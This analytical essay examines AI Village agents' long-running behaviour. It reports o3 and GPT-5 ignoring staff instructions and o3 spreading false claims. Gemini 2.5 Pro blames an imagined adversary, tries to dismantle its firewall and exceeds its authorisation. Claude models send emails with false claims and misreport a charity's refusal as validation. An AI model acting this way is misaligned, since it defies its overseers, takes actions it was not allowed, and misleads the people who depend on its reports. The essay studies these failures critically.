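The two accounts also differ on the second vote. According to the AI-written summary, the audience chose to have the hero trust a friend with the rebellion, but Schiavo says they chose to have the hero join the authorities. Her account is more reliable because she counted the hands. The summary's mistake is trivial, but much of the detail about the goals that followed comes from similar summaries.

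While the agents were trying to order Schiavo a cheese pizza without a credit card, a running group nearby offered the audience its spare pizzas. Somebody who saw only the pizzas arrive might have credited the agents. To a lesser degree, guests might also have given the agents too much credit for the event as a whole, because they saw a story, a host and a crowd but not the month of dead ends beforehand. Staff had ended the search for a venue and supplied the livestream, and viewers had corrected several of the agents' mistakes.

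The agents drew about a quarter of the crowd they wanted. But they kept to the goal for over a month, which Binksmith found notable because their prompt did not remind them of it.

### Spreadsheets in place of goals

o3 had kept records since the fundraiser, when this hardly stood out because most of the team was doing the same. From July it did stand out, because o3 went on keeping records when staff had asked for something else.

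The dates and kinds of goal below follow AI Digest's timeline, which leaves out some of the goals and holidays in between.

| Goal in 2025 | How the agents worked | o3's main occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, 2 April to 9 May | Together | Images and a donation tracker, from 16 April |
| Park event, 16 May to 18 June | Together | Venue search and mailing list |
| Benchmark, 18 July to 12 August | Together on the design, then each alone | Everyone's score sheet |
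| Games, 18 to 22 August | Each alone | Search for a lost spreadsheet |
| Debates, 1 to 5 September | In two teams | Debating, then supposed bugs |
| Human-subjects study, 8 to 19 September | Together | Supposed bugs |
| Poverty reduction, 20 to 31 October | Together | Code for processing data |
| Substack, 17 to 28 November | Each alone | Repairs to the October code |

During the benchmark goal, staff wanted the agents to design a set of tests and then take them. o3 took charge of the master score sheet and logged the others' progress. According to the AI Village blog in September, o3's "master spreadsheet" had 856 rows, and o3 had for weeks ignored every prompt to work on the Village's goals.

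At least one of its searches was for a real spreadsheet. During the August holiday, the agents had started a project to collect environmental data, and o3 had put the data in a sheet that nobody could find afterwards. The agents asked staff for help, but staff could not find it either and assumed, after the 93 contacts, that the agents had imagined it. The sheet existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it. Searching for a spreadsheet instead of playing games was a bad use of the week, but part of the search may have been an attempt to finish an earlier job.

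The scaffold could encourage this. o3's notes about the missing sheet stayed in its memory file when the goal changed, and if the prompt still lacked a reminder of the current goal, the old task could easily stay more prominent than the new one. But most of the other agents played the games with nearly the same scaffold, so something about o3 itself must have contributed too.

GPT-5 offers a partial check on this, because it joined on 18 August with no memories of earlier goals. It started its first goal, the games week, by making a spreadsheet. In the September study it spent most of its time helping o3 list bugs. It could have picked up the habit from o3, but the habit continued long after o3 left. In July 2026 staff asked GPT-5 to be the Village's prankster. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5 prepared some harmless surprises for web pages and then ran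 hundreds of checks on whether they had gone live. From late August it issued certificates that chapters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's serial novels were online, and at one point it issued certificates for those certificates. It carried on after the goal ended on 9 November 2026.

When Binksmith objected to all this documentation, GPT-5 replied, "I agree that my 'evidence discipline' has become overbearing." The word "become" suggests that the habit had grown, but agents in the Village readily agree with criticism, so one polite reply is weak evidence. GPT-5's record-keeping meets one condition for value drift, since it persisted after somebody pointed out that it was getting in the way. But GPT-5 already had the habit when it joined the Village, so it doesn't meet another condition.

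### The debate week

On 1 September staff asked the agents to debate in two teams, with one agent as judge. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* counts ten debates, on subjects such as universal basic income and autonomous weapons. Agents forfeited many speeches because they missed their turn or were still preparing on their computers. Tekofsky names o3 as the winner, so o3 could do an assigned task when it took part.

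On the third day Binksmith repeated the goal word for word and added that almost all the "bugs" the agents had been reporting were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. By the last two days the agents had nevertheless stopped debating and were listing and testing bugs. They could not reproduce 48% of those listed, and Claude Opus 4.1 announced that this "strongly validates Adam's hypothesis". Opus 4.1 seems to have taken Binksmith's remark as a theory to test, although he had offered it as a reason to drop the subject.

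The agents may also have thought they had already done what he asked, since he hadn't said how many debates to hold. Tekofsky observes that even the agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. But it is hard to keep misreading a goal this way when the person in charge has just restated it. The agents also knew who was in charge. When a stranger emailed them in Russian to say they should start debating, they checked with Binksmith and refused to take orders from anyone else.

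The agents' activity the week before suggests another explanation. Staff had told them to pursue whatever they liked, and they had spent much of that week documenting supposed bugs too. The debates interrupted that project, and they later went back to it. This is some evidence of a preference, because they had chosen the project when nobody had given them a task. But they recorded the bugs because they mistakenly believed the bugs were real, and o3 had begun the list after Gemini 2.5 Pro complained about its computer.

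### The study without conditions

The next goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how much people trust AI recommendations. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design with three factors, two with three levels and one with two. That makes 18 conditions and, with five scenarios for each, 90 versions of the material. Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* gives 90 conditions, apparently counting each version separately.

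After two weeks the agents had 39 responses. Opus 4.1 had planned to assign people to conditions by the last digit of their birth year, and it included a survey question about the digit. But it never built the step that would have used the answer. On the last day it discovered that nobody had been assigned to a condition, so the agents had nothing to compare.

Opus 4.1 kept working on the experiment. It wrote the survey, tested it, looked for participants and analysed the responses. Tekofsky thinks the agents lost track when they had to scale down their design, and ended up merging the recruitment form with the experiment. She adds that students often make similar mistakes in their first studies.

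o3 and GPT-5 barely worked on the experiment. On the fourth day a staff member, Zak, told the agents to stop documenting bugs, choose something they could carry out and start running it. The two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and 3.7 Sonnet, did most of the work that followed. o3 kept to its list, which reached 26 entries, and GPT-5 mostly helped with it. GPT-5 also wrote a sensible survey of its own, which falsely promised payment and ethical review, and showed it to nobody. Since all the agents had read the same message, an unclear instruction cannot be the main reason why these two ignored it.

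o3 did break off once to recruit participants on the forum Hacker News. While creating an account it forgot to tick the box saying that it was not a robot, and it waited an hour for a confirmation email that never came. It went back and ticked the box, failed the audio test that followed and returned to its bugs. This looks more like an agent that slipped back into a familiar task after a setback than one that had rejected the goal.

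The list was also partly based on a real problem. Its most serious entry was that links to shared documents stopped working after their sixth use. Tekofsky suspects that o3 made up the six-use limit, but the links did break. She thinks agents probably cut off or garbled them when shortening their memory files. o3's explanation was wrong, but each new broken link seemed to prove that its investigation was needed.

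A false belief explains part of o3's conduct in September, but a habit that survived the correction of that belief must explain the rest. At the end of September, staff set a week of mutual "therapy", and o3 said its main weakness was blaming outside bugs instead of questioning its own approach. That description was accurate, but in November o3 was again trying one failing repair after another.

### The Substack goal and o3's removal

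On 17 November Binksmith asked each agent to start its own blog on Substack and build an audience independently. Most published something on the first day. Claude Opus 4.5, which arrived a week later, kept publishing and gained 98 subscribers within a week. On 27 November Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the Claude Opus and Sonnet models published posts, while o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the 17th.

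o3 was trying to repair an automatic process that ran the code from the October goal of reducing poverty. That goal had ended with the agents spending their last day on an indentation error in a configuration file, and the error was still troubling them a month later. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) describes more than 17 failed runs in a row. For part of this time o3 was editing a duplicate of the file in the wrong folder, so its corrections had no effect. The summary speaks of nine days of debugging but dates the crisis itself to only three.

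o3 had neither forgotten how to pursue a goal nor obviously found a new one. It was still working on the previous month's. Of the readings considered so far, unfinished business fits this episode best, and the memory file is the likely means by which it carried over.

Several other agents left their blogs to help. Their motives are clearer, because o3 had asked them to. Over o3's whole stay, agents agreed to 96% of its requests and carried out 71%. Opus 4.5 and others later called their response gullible and said they had let o3 lure them "off-mission". They had been distracted into putting the latest request ahead of their standing instruction, a common weakness in models trained to be helpful.

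By the end, the agents had also discovered that they saw different versions of the same code, and some concluded that they were living in divergent realities. A simpler explanation for much of this is that each agent can keep its own copy of the code on its own computer, and the copies differ until somebody syncs them.

Sage removed o3 when the Substack goal ended. o3's last working day was Friday 28 November according to its own memory file, though AI Digest's profile gives 30 November. According to Tekofsky, Sage removed it because it had spread false information to the other agents for months. Sage was reacting to the harm o3 did to others rather than to its neglect of the goals. GPT-5 also neglected goals to work on spreadsheets, and it was still in the Village a year later.

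### How much had changed "over time"

These episodes support Tekofsky's claim that the agents' proclivities "overrode explicit instructions". Staff explicitly told the agents to debate and, a week later, to stop listing bugs, but o3 continued its list after both messages.

Her claim that this happened "over time" is correct if it means that o3 and GPT-5 repeatedly put their own habits first over many months. The evidence that these habits formed or strengthened in the Village is much weaker. o3 was inventing resources and claiming the lead within about two months of its arrival, and GPT-5 began its first goal with a spreadsheet.

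Two observations point to a change in o3. First, Binksmith said in mid-2025 that it had been hallucinating "more and more as things have gone on", though he could not tell whether errors were building up in its memory and suspected that much of it was just the model's personality. This was an impression rather than a count, and more hallucination does not necessarily mean that o3's goals had changed. Second, o3 worked on some part of the shared goal during both the fundraiser and the park event, however badly, but from July onwards it often did not.

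The change in July coincided with several others. Sage began to set goals that each agent had to pursue alone, such as playing games. Keeping a donation tracker helps a team of fundraisers somewhat, but keeping other agents' scores does not help an agent finish its own game, so the same habit could look like support in April and like abandoning the goal in August. The switch to solo goals cannot explain the September study, a team effort that o3 ignored almost completely. By then viewers could no longer use the chat to call o3 back to its task. Tekofsky writes that the chat closed in the middle of the merchandise contest, which ended in July, while Binksmith dates the closing to August. o3's memory file had also had months to fill up with unfinished work.

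o3's last memory file contains the best hint of a real change in priorities. In it, o3 called itself the custodian of the team's software. It gave its mission as preserving proof that the agents' computers had diverged, packing up its files with a recovery guide, and publishing some farewell documents. Finding readers for a blog was not on the list. If o3 started without such a mission, acquired it in the Village and then held on to it against instructions, that would be value drift. AI Digest has released about 165,000 memory entries from all the agents to researchers, who could look for the point at which o3 first gave itself this role. It was already calling itself "ops lead" by the middle of 2025, so the role may go back almost to the beginning.

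## Gemini 2.5 Pro: despair and claims of sabotage, 2025 to 2026

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village eight days after o3 and was still there a year after Sage removed o3. By late November 2026 it had been active for 2,038 hours, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile by Claude Sonnet 5.5. In that time it published a plea for help, announced that an intelligent enemy was tampering with its computer, retracted that claim, and wrote thousands of chapters and poems. Gemini is a better test case than o3 because staff and other agents corrected its beliefs several times, and the record shows what it did next.

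### The merchandise contest

On 26 June 2025 staff asked each of the four agents to open a merchandise store and said the one with the most profit would win. Gemini compared two print-on-demand companies, which make an item only when somebody buys it, and chose Printful. It planned to sell a picture of a neural network blooming like a flower. Then viewers filled the chat with invented market news about a boom in Japanese bears, and Gemini switched to a bear T-shirt.

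Binksmith reviewed the agents' Printful accounts when the contest ended on 16 July and announced the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces. The table compares those results with the number of orders each agent thought it had, according to the agents' own statements and an AI-written summary.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders it thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
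| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

Gemini therefore did sell something, although AI Digest's AI-written summary, *Create your own merch store*, reports that Gemini never managed to list a product. Binksmith's figures are more reliable because he took them from the shop's accounts, while the summary may repeat what Gemini was telling everyone in the chat.

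Gemini's own account is wrong in the same direction. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, written after the contest, Gemini describes racing to list its shirt with one day left. Staff added corrections to the post, noting that Gemini had opened its store 13 days before the end and uploaded the shirt with five days left.

The same post describes two weeks of "system failures". Gemini complained that Printful's "Publish" button did nothing, that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue, and that its design files had become inaccessible. Then its terminal, browser and email seemed to break as well. Staff found that Gemini had caused most of these problems itself by clicking in the wrong place or filling in forms incorrectly, but they confirmed that a scaffold fault had affected its terminal at one point.

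Other agents made similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that refused to work because the store's name was too long, until a viewer told it so. During the contest, however, staff closed the chat to viewers, and the AI Village blog dates Gemini's breakdown to the period after that. Gemini lost its most patient helpers at about the time its tone changed. (Staff reopened the chat on 16 July for a holiday, which may be why accounts differ on whether it closed in July or August.)

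### The plea for help and the pep talk

On 9 July Gemini published an article called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a site that lets people post without verifying an email address. It had already emailed the Village's help desk and ignored the reply, and its store had been open for about six days, but it believed the article was its only way to reach anyone.

Two staff members, Zak and Larissa, stepped in the next day. Zak found that Gemini was misusing the function that looks up a button's coordinates, so it clicked on the wrong things. Staff restarted the computer and gave Gemini a pep talk. According to Tekofsky, the pep talk finally convinced the agent that it was mostly failing to click buttons. Going by the dates in the staff's corrections, Gemini uploaded its T-shirt about a day later.

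Gemini went back to work quickly after its misclicks were explained, which fits a false belief much better than it fits Gemini no longer caring about sales. The restart and the advice on clicking may have helped as much as the encouragement.

Staff and observers describe Gemini's state that summer as despair or a mental health crisis. The article shows how Gemini described its situation and the record shows what it did, but we can't tell from either whether it felt anything.

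The belief returned within a week. On 17 July, according to AI Digest's summary of the holiday, Gemini wrote to the help desk about "critical" faults. A viewer pointed out that the site was blocking Gemini because it was trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. By September its memory file contained reminders not to get discouraged and not to blame technical problems on outside causes. Tekofsky thought these notes had turned it into a plucky hero who perseveres against a broken interface. That attitude may help Gemini answer an email it would otherwise give up on, but it still believes the interface is broken.

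### The growing list of named bugs

When staff asked the agents to play games in August 2025, Gemini tried about twenty and declared them all broken. In the early 2026 interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalls that one was an idle game, which progresses without the player doing anything. Gemini was doing very well at it before deciding that it was broken too.

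Gemini's complaints had also prompted o3's September bug list. Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* credits Gemini with leading that effort, but Sage reports that o3 led it.

The habit continued after the week of mutual "therapy" at the end of September. In October, during the poverty goal, Gemini appointed itself coordinator and sent messages such as "Your goal is countermanded". In November it published 17 posts on its new blog, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

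By then Gemini was naming its troubles, with names including Schrodinger's Repository, the Seven Layers of Validation Hell and the Paperclip-Labyrinth. Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside enthusiasts who followed the Village for many hours, call Gemini the "Bug Czar". At least one of the bugs started when Gemini saw a chat icon that did not exist, clicked where it thought the icon was, and opened the calculator. This became the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini also reported receiving messages through the imaginary icon, while using the real chat to tell others that it could not reach them.

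A false belief probably lasts longer when it has a name. A phrase like "blocked by the Paperclip-Labyrinth" is short enough to keep easily when an agent shortens its file, and it presupposes that the labyrinth exists.

On 9 December 2025, the Village's Day 252, Binksmith told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini accepted this completely. It recorded the event as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that the failures it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes."

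Kozobarich and Horwitz describe another crisis during a chess tournament that the agents organised. On the last day, Gemini told the help desk that "game-breaking bugs" were keeping it from playing. Staff answered that Gemini could just do its best with workarounds, since it was the last day. Gemini called their conduct "deeply disappointing" and withdrew. It then appointed itself the tournament's historian and compared itself to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed.

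Gemini seems to have changed its aim here as well as its view of the facts. It stopped trying to play and took some satisfaction in recording how the others struggled. But the tournament was nearly over, so it lost little by leaving. The staff also hadn't told Gemini in their reply that the bugs were its own mistakes, so we can't tell from this episode whether another clear correction would have brought it back.

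### How a memory file keeps a mistake alive

Tekofsky proposed an explanation for Gemini's relapses in September 2025, on the AI Village blog. It depends on the way agents write and shorten their own memory files, and works roughly like this:

1. Gemini clicks just beside a button and the page does not change.
2. It guesses that the system is at fault and records a bug in its memory file.
3. The file comes back in every later prompt. Once it holds 37 such entries, the next unresponsive button looks like one more bug, and Gemini records a 38th.
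4. Somebody explains that the interface is fine and Gemini misclicked. This adds one line to the file, against 38.
5. The file grows too long and Gemini has to summarise it. An accurate summary of 38 bugs and one denial will mostly be about bugs.

The number 37 is an illustration, not a count that Tekofsky reports. Her account explains well why Gemini found it so hard to work out the truth by itself. It explains Gemini's response to corrections less well, because a language model does not settle a question by counting the lines of its prompt on each side. In December a single message led Gemini to renounce all its talk of bugs, however many entries it had.

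Making a correction last may be harder than making it, because Gemini keeps misclicking. AI Digest's profile of Gemini lists 176 computer actions per active hour. If one action in a hundred failed and Gemini blamed the system every time, four hours of work a day would add seven new entries, and it would have 37 again in little more than five days. Gemini's weights stay fixed, so it can't get better at clicking with practice, as a person would. A correction is likely to last only if it becomes a rule that Gemini applies before it writes anything down, such as "try the click again with the lookup function."

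Shortening a memory file can also make a note more alarming. Tekofsky traced Gemini 3.1 Pro's fear of certain discussion threads during the 2026 fundraiser to a plain list of threads that were not worth its time. When the agent consolidated its memory, it turned the list into a warning to avoid the threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The idea of danger came from this one rewrite, without a build-up of earlier errors, and the agent would then read it in every later prompt as something it already knew.

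When an agent rewrites what happened, it can also leave out the person who corrected it. Gemini 3 Pro, which was in the Village from November 2025 to March 2026, did not believe Binksmith when he said the bugs it reported were its own mistakes. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing, without mentioning Binksmith. Its notes were now right about those bugs, but they gave it no reason to trust him sooner the next time.

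### How other agents came to believe in the bugs

Gemini's beliefs reached the other agents through the chat. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the Claude models, usually the steadiest in the Village, gradually accepted Gemini's technical-sounding talk of problems like "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization" and stopped attempting tasks they could do. At various times agents also decided that staff were gaslighting them or had not spoken to them for two months. The two observers call their essay far from rigorous, and they do not count how many agents changed their behaviour or for how long.

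Gemini does not seem to have been unusually persuasive. Other agents agreed to 97% of its requests in AI Digest's count, but they also agreed to 96% of o3's. Agreeing to a request is different from accepting a belief, but agents in the Village do both readily.

In *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), Zack Davis describes a case that did not involve Gemini. He had left a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog asking whether its training made it gullible, and Opus 4.5 had replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own blog by mistake, did not find it, and announced that the comment did not exist. Opus 4.5 then concluded that it had hallucinated its reply, and published a post about this before a reader pointed out that the reply was there. The agents that believed Gemini's claims about bugs therefore already had the weakness that let those claims spread.

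Staff once made matters worse by being wrong themselves. Kozobarich writes that agents hallucinated a document, spent a day searching for it, and took it as gaslighting when humans told them it did not exist. The document appears to be o3's unnamed spreadsheet of August 2025, which Sage has admitted did exist.

The second instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which joined months later, described the incident in a history of the Village as "a formative moment". It wrote that the agents had chosen to trust their shared experience over official pronouncements. They were right to do so that time, but once that lesson is part of the Village's history, it also gives agents a reason to disregard staff who truthfully tell them they misclicked.

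### The Manifesto and the help of fifteen agents

By June 2026 Gemini blamed its troubles on an intelligent adversary rather than faulty software. In a "Hostile Environment Manifesto," it claimed "irrefutable proof" that this adversary was acting through the system. A reader's comment on a Google DeepMind research update quotes another line, in which the adversary's methods range "from reality fabrication to psychological warfare."

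Much of what is known about the following days comes from AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the narrative. While other agents were playing text adventures, Gemini documented "systemic hostile attacks" on its computer 58 times. It kept repeating "The watch is unbroken" and was trying to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, to publish the Manifesto there.

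On 22 June Tekofsky gave all the agents a new goal, to help Gemini. Gemini could let them operate its computer remotely. She asked the other agents to stay true to what they thought was logical and real, and to support only actions they believed would improve Gemini's situation.

Gemini asked fifteen models in the chat to help it break through what it believed was a network blockade. It had just searched the web for a program to control its firewall, and the search had worked normally. Gemini concluded that its query had been specific enough to get past the adversary's keyword filter. With this reasoning, it would treat any search result, failed or successful, as evidence of the blockade.

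Gemini 2.5 Pro then decided to dismantle the firewall. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried therapeutic language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that there was no adversary, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took over its computer without asking. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that they were all pressuring Gemini 2.5 Pro at once and suggested that everyone wait for it to reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed using Firestarter, a firewall program abandoned in 2005.

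A test finally changed Gemini's mind. It agreed that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative" and ran two harmless checks first. One used curl, a standard program, to fetch something from the internet, and the other simulated installing new software. Both succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that any firewall produces blocked connections like the ones Gemini had noticed. Gemini declared its hypothesis disproved and wrote, "I am formally retracting my 'hostile adversary' framework."

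Tekofsky writes in AI Village's *Saving Gemini* that the recovery took nine minutes. AI Digest's narrative places her request at 16:00 and the agents' main explanation just after 17:00, so the two accounts may cover different parts of the conversation. Either way, Gemini took at most a little over an hour to give up a belief it had held for weeks.

Gemini installed Hyphanet anyway and used it to publish an account of its retraction. The group's influence on Gemini was mixed. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered to write Gemini a new manifesto about "The Unbroken Watch", and Sonnet 4.6 objected.

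The correction was in Gemini's memory file at the end of the day and still there a week later. Tekofsky writes that Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at them. It went back to struggling with its interface, and "everything is now a bug." According to AI Digest's profile, the retraction did not last long. The profile doesn't date the relapse, which may be these complaints about bugs or a later return to claims about the adversary. Tekofsky's account is better evidence for the first week, because she looked at the memory file.

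### Fiction, poems and the census

On 6 July 2026 Gemini received the goal of writing a web serial, and it wrote very quickly for the next four months. Its command line did not work, so it pasted chapters into the chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 formatted them, fixed plot contradictions and published them. According to the AI-written profile, it had passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October. Gemini then took another novel, *The Weaver's Apprentice*, from chapter 123 to chapter 567 in about three days. It wrote its thousandth poem on 30 October and had more than 4,400 a week later. It rewrote one of them, "The Financier", at least 23 times.

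Gemini still sometimes mistook its own actions for an outside threat. It once warned of an "unauthorized" fake serial, then admitted that the serial was its own work. Twice it misread a list and panicked, thinking all its code repositories had vanished. But it kept to the assigned goal, which it had not done in June. The goal itself may have helped, because writing a novel by pasting text into a chat window leaves far fewer chances to misclick than running a shop.

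In the autumn, Nervli, a human artist who works with Gemini, passed it a message suggesting that Google might be about to retire its model. Gemini wrote a calm farewell. When the news turned out to be wrong, it wrote, "I had made peace with my own erasure." The tone is very different from that of the trapped AI of July 2025, but being cut off from help is a different situation from facing retirement, and Gemini had by then spent months writing fiction.

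On 11 November the agents began a census of the world's AI agents. Gemini's job was to add changes to the shared code, but only with explicit authorisation. It reviewed changes that nobody had assigned to it, approved one after checking three of its twelve items, and responded to an order to publish that was meant for someone else. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop, and each time Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction." On 21 November it logged five sessions of "proactive" review in under an hour. It also reported that the census website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed.

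### Whether the misalignment compounded

Sage's staff wrote later in 2026 that, according to a deeper analysis, despair did push Gemini into misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against what its overseers want. A stronger claim is that the misalignment compounds, so that each misaligned act makes the next more likely.

Gemini's history up to June 2026 fits this quite well. It first blamed broken buttons, then "systemic hostility", and then an intelligent enemy. Its conduct also got worse. In July 2025 it ignored an email from the help desk. In the chess tournament it quit and blamed the staff. In June 2026 it neglected the week's goal and tried to take down its firewall, which could have done real damage on a computer that held anything valuable. The memory mechanism plausibly links these stages, because each explanation was in the memory file when Gemini looked for the next.

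But observers picked out these episodes because they were dramatic, and nobody has published a month-by-month count of Gemini's complaints or refusals. Without one, we can't easily tell whether Gemini steadily got worse or had a constant tendency that showed more strongly in certain tasks. The quick recovery in June also suggests that whatever built up over time was false beliefs rather than a change in values. False beliefs can grow for months and collapse after one good test, but if Gemini had come to value resisting staff for its own sake, a successful download probably wouldn't have changed its mind.

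Another difficulty is that Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar outlook within three months of joining. It described the Village as an adversary that "evolves specific resistances" and treated clearing its inbox as a "war of attrition". It may have picked up some of this from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the chat, but at least one theory was its own. When buttons responded slowly during the chess tournament, it decided that a tired human must be pressing them, and it used the Village's tool for requesting human help to ask somebody to have a cup of coffee. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows similarly dramatic language from a third Gemini, whose memory file in November 2026 described its 63 followers on a social network as secured against "structural decay".

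Research outside the Village also suggests that the tendency comes partly from training. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo and colleagues put models under pressure for several turns and scored how much frustration they expressed. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, reached what the paper calls high negative emotion in over 70% of eight-turn conversations. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, even though it had no memories built up over months. Gemini Flash also fell into spirals of self-criticism, but neither it nor Gemini Pro became incoherent as Gemma did.

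Gemini models also readily tell stories in which they are the victim. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) reports how several models answered therapy-style questions. Gemini described its training as a childhood with "Strict Parents" and connected this to a current fear of making mistakes and being replaced. None of the prompts had called it anxious or traumatised.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried to find where in training the negative emotion arises. It fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on prompts from another model's training set, with answers from various models. Negative emotion fell with the new prompts, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. The team suspects a cause specific to Gemini's usual set of prompts. But Gemini trained on the other model's data still expressed more negative emotion than the other model did, so part of the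 tendency may date from before fine-tuning. These results are preliminary and concern a later, smaller Gemini, but they make it less likely that Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair came purely from its time in the Village.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) offers some support for the idea that distress leads to bad conduct. Repeatedly rejecting a model's answers made it sound more frustrated. After four rejected answers to ordinary requests, its frustration score had risen by 4.25 points on the study's scale. Rejection also increased rule-breaking, but the effect did not carry over to a different task, correcting errors in arithmetic. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on calmly worded solutions and on examples of finding and fixing a mistake, its frustration rose less under rejection. This suggests that Gemini might benefit from practice in handling its own errors, which it lacks.

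Sage's staff also report that impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, have not driven the Village's agents to desperate strategies. They suspect this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success. They make an exception for Gemini, for which being a long-running agent seems to be an "impossible task". The description fits, since Gemini struggles with easy and hard goals alike. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any trouble Gemini has could be attributed to an impossible task after the fact.

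### Beliefs, mood or values

Gemini's beliefs clearly changed more than once, and so did its mood, in the limited sense of the tone of its writing. Neither kind of change amounts to value drift. The tone went from the plea of 2025 to the defiance of June 2026 and then to the calm farewell. Its reasoning summaries had turned breezy by February 2026, but another model may have been writing them.

The best evidence for a change of values is the period before 22 June 2026, when Gemini put exposing its supposed adversary ahead of the goal that staff had set. This priority was new and lasted for weeks. But after the correction, Gemini stopped believing in the adversary and accepted its assigned goals again, as it had gone back to its T-shirt after the pep talk a year earlier. An agent really under attack might reasonably put other work aside, so Gemini's conduct in June could come from a very wrong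 idea of its circumstances rather than a new value.

Gemini's tendency to blame its tools before checking has been much more persistent. It continued after the pep talk, the December correction and the June intervention, and was still present in November 2026. But Gemini already did this in the first goals it worked on without help, and later Gemini models do it too. It's also a habit in how Gemini explains failure, and could hinder an agent equally whatever its values were.

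Gemini's disregard for the limits of its role is closer to a matter of values, since it kept overstepping after GPT-6 Astra told it to stop. It is unclear whether this behavior is new. In 2025 Gemini was better known for giving up than for doing too much, but it was already overriding other agents' goals that October, and before the census it had seldom held a job that was mainly waiting for permission.

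Gemini does treat failure differently in its latest memory file. It now calls itself a writer who became an engineer, and describes a "transformation forged in public failure". It blames four failed changes to the census code on its own overconfidence, whereas in 2025 it would probably have blamed a new bug and given it a name. This account was at most ten days old at the time, and the corrections of July and December 2025 had also looked convincing at first.

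## The Claude models' outreach emails and exaggerated reports

The Village's Claude models more often made their situation look better than it was, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose mistakes usually made its situation look worse. Over about two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) tried to send about 300 emails to charities, games journalists and others. Tekofsky reports on the AI Village blog that most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

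The claims became bolder as the agents wrote more emails. Until then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seemed to Tekofsky to be the most truthful agent in the Village. A viewer might well suspect, then, that it and the others had come to care less about the truth.

### Two email campaigns

On 20 October staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking which public benefits people qualify for. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the tool worked and covered six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them. On 28 October Gemini 2.5 Pro told everyone to email charities instead, and by the end of the day they had written to more than 50 organisations. The next day they sent reminders stressing a "TODAY ONLY" deadline, although there was no obvious reason for a free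 website to have one.

The next goal, from 3 November, was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents copied Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups. A week later they began emailing journalists, podcast hosts, schools and healthcare organisations to promote their version.

The sources disagree about how many emails there were. Sage's post originally stated that the agents "sent" about 300, and Willison (2025) quotes that wording in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The post now says "attempted to send". AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal counts 60 to 70 or more, and AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* counts 120 to 150. Together these are well short of 300, though AI models wrote both summaries and may have left out failed attempts.

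The summary of the puzzle goal also reports much better delivery, with all 60 of Haiku 4.5's healthcare emails arriving and only 6 of 29 emails to technology and gaming contacts bouncing. But an email that doesn't bounce may still go to an inbox that nobody reads, and Haiku was guessing addresses by putting "wellness@" in front of an organisation's domain. By the end of the campaign the game had attracted 25 visitors, about half of them through the emails. That is more consistent with a few dozen people having read the emails than with a hundred or more.

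### How a refusal became an endorsement

Heifer International, a US charity best known for giving farm animals to poor families, was the only organisation to give the agents a real answer about the benefits tool. Two of its staff replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and both clearly refused. As Tekofsky summarises the reply to Sonnet 4.5, Heifer could not accept the request and had a complex selection procedure. The agents then turned this into an endorsement:

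1. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had engaged with the email, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". The reply showed no such thing.
2. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "declined" the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.
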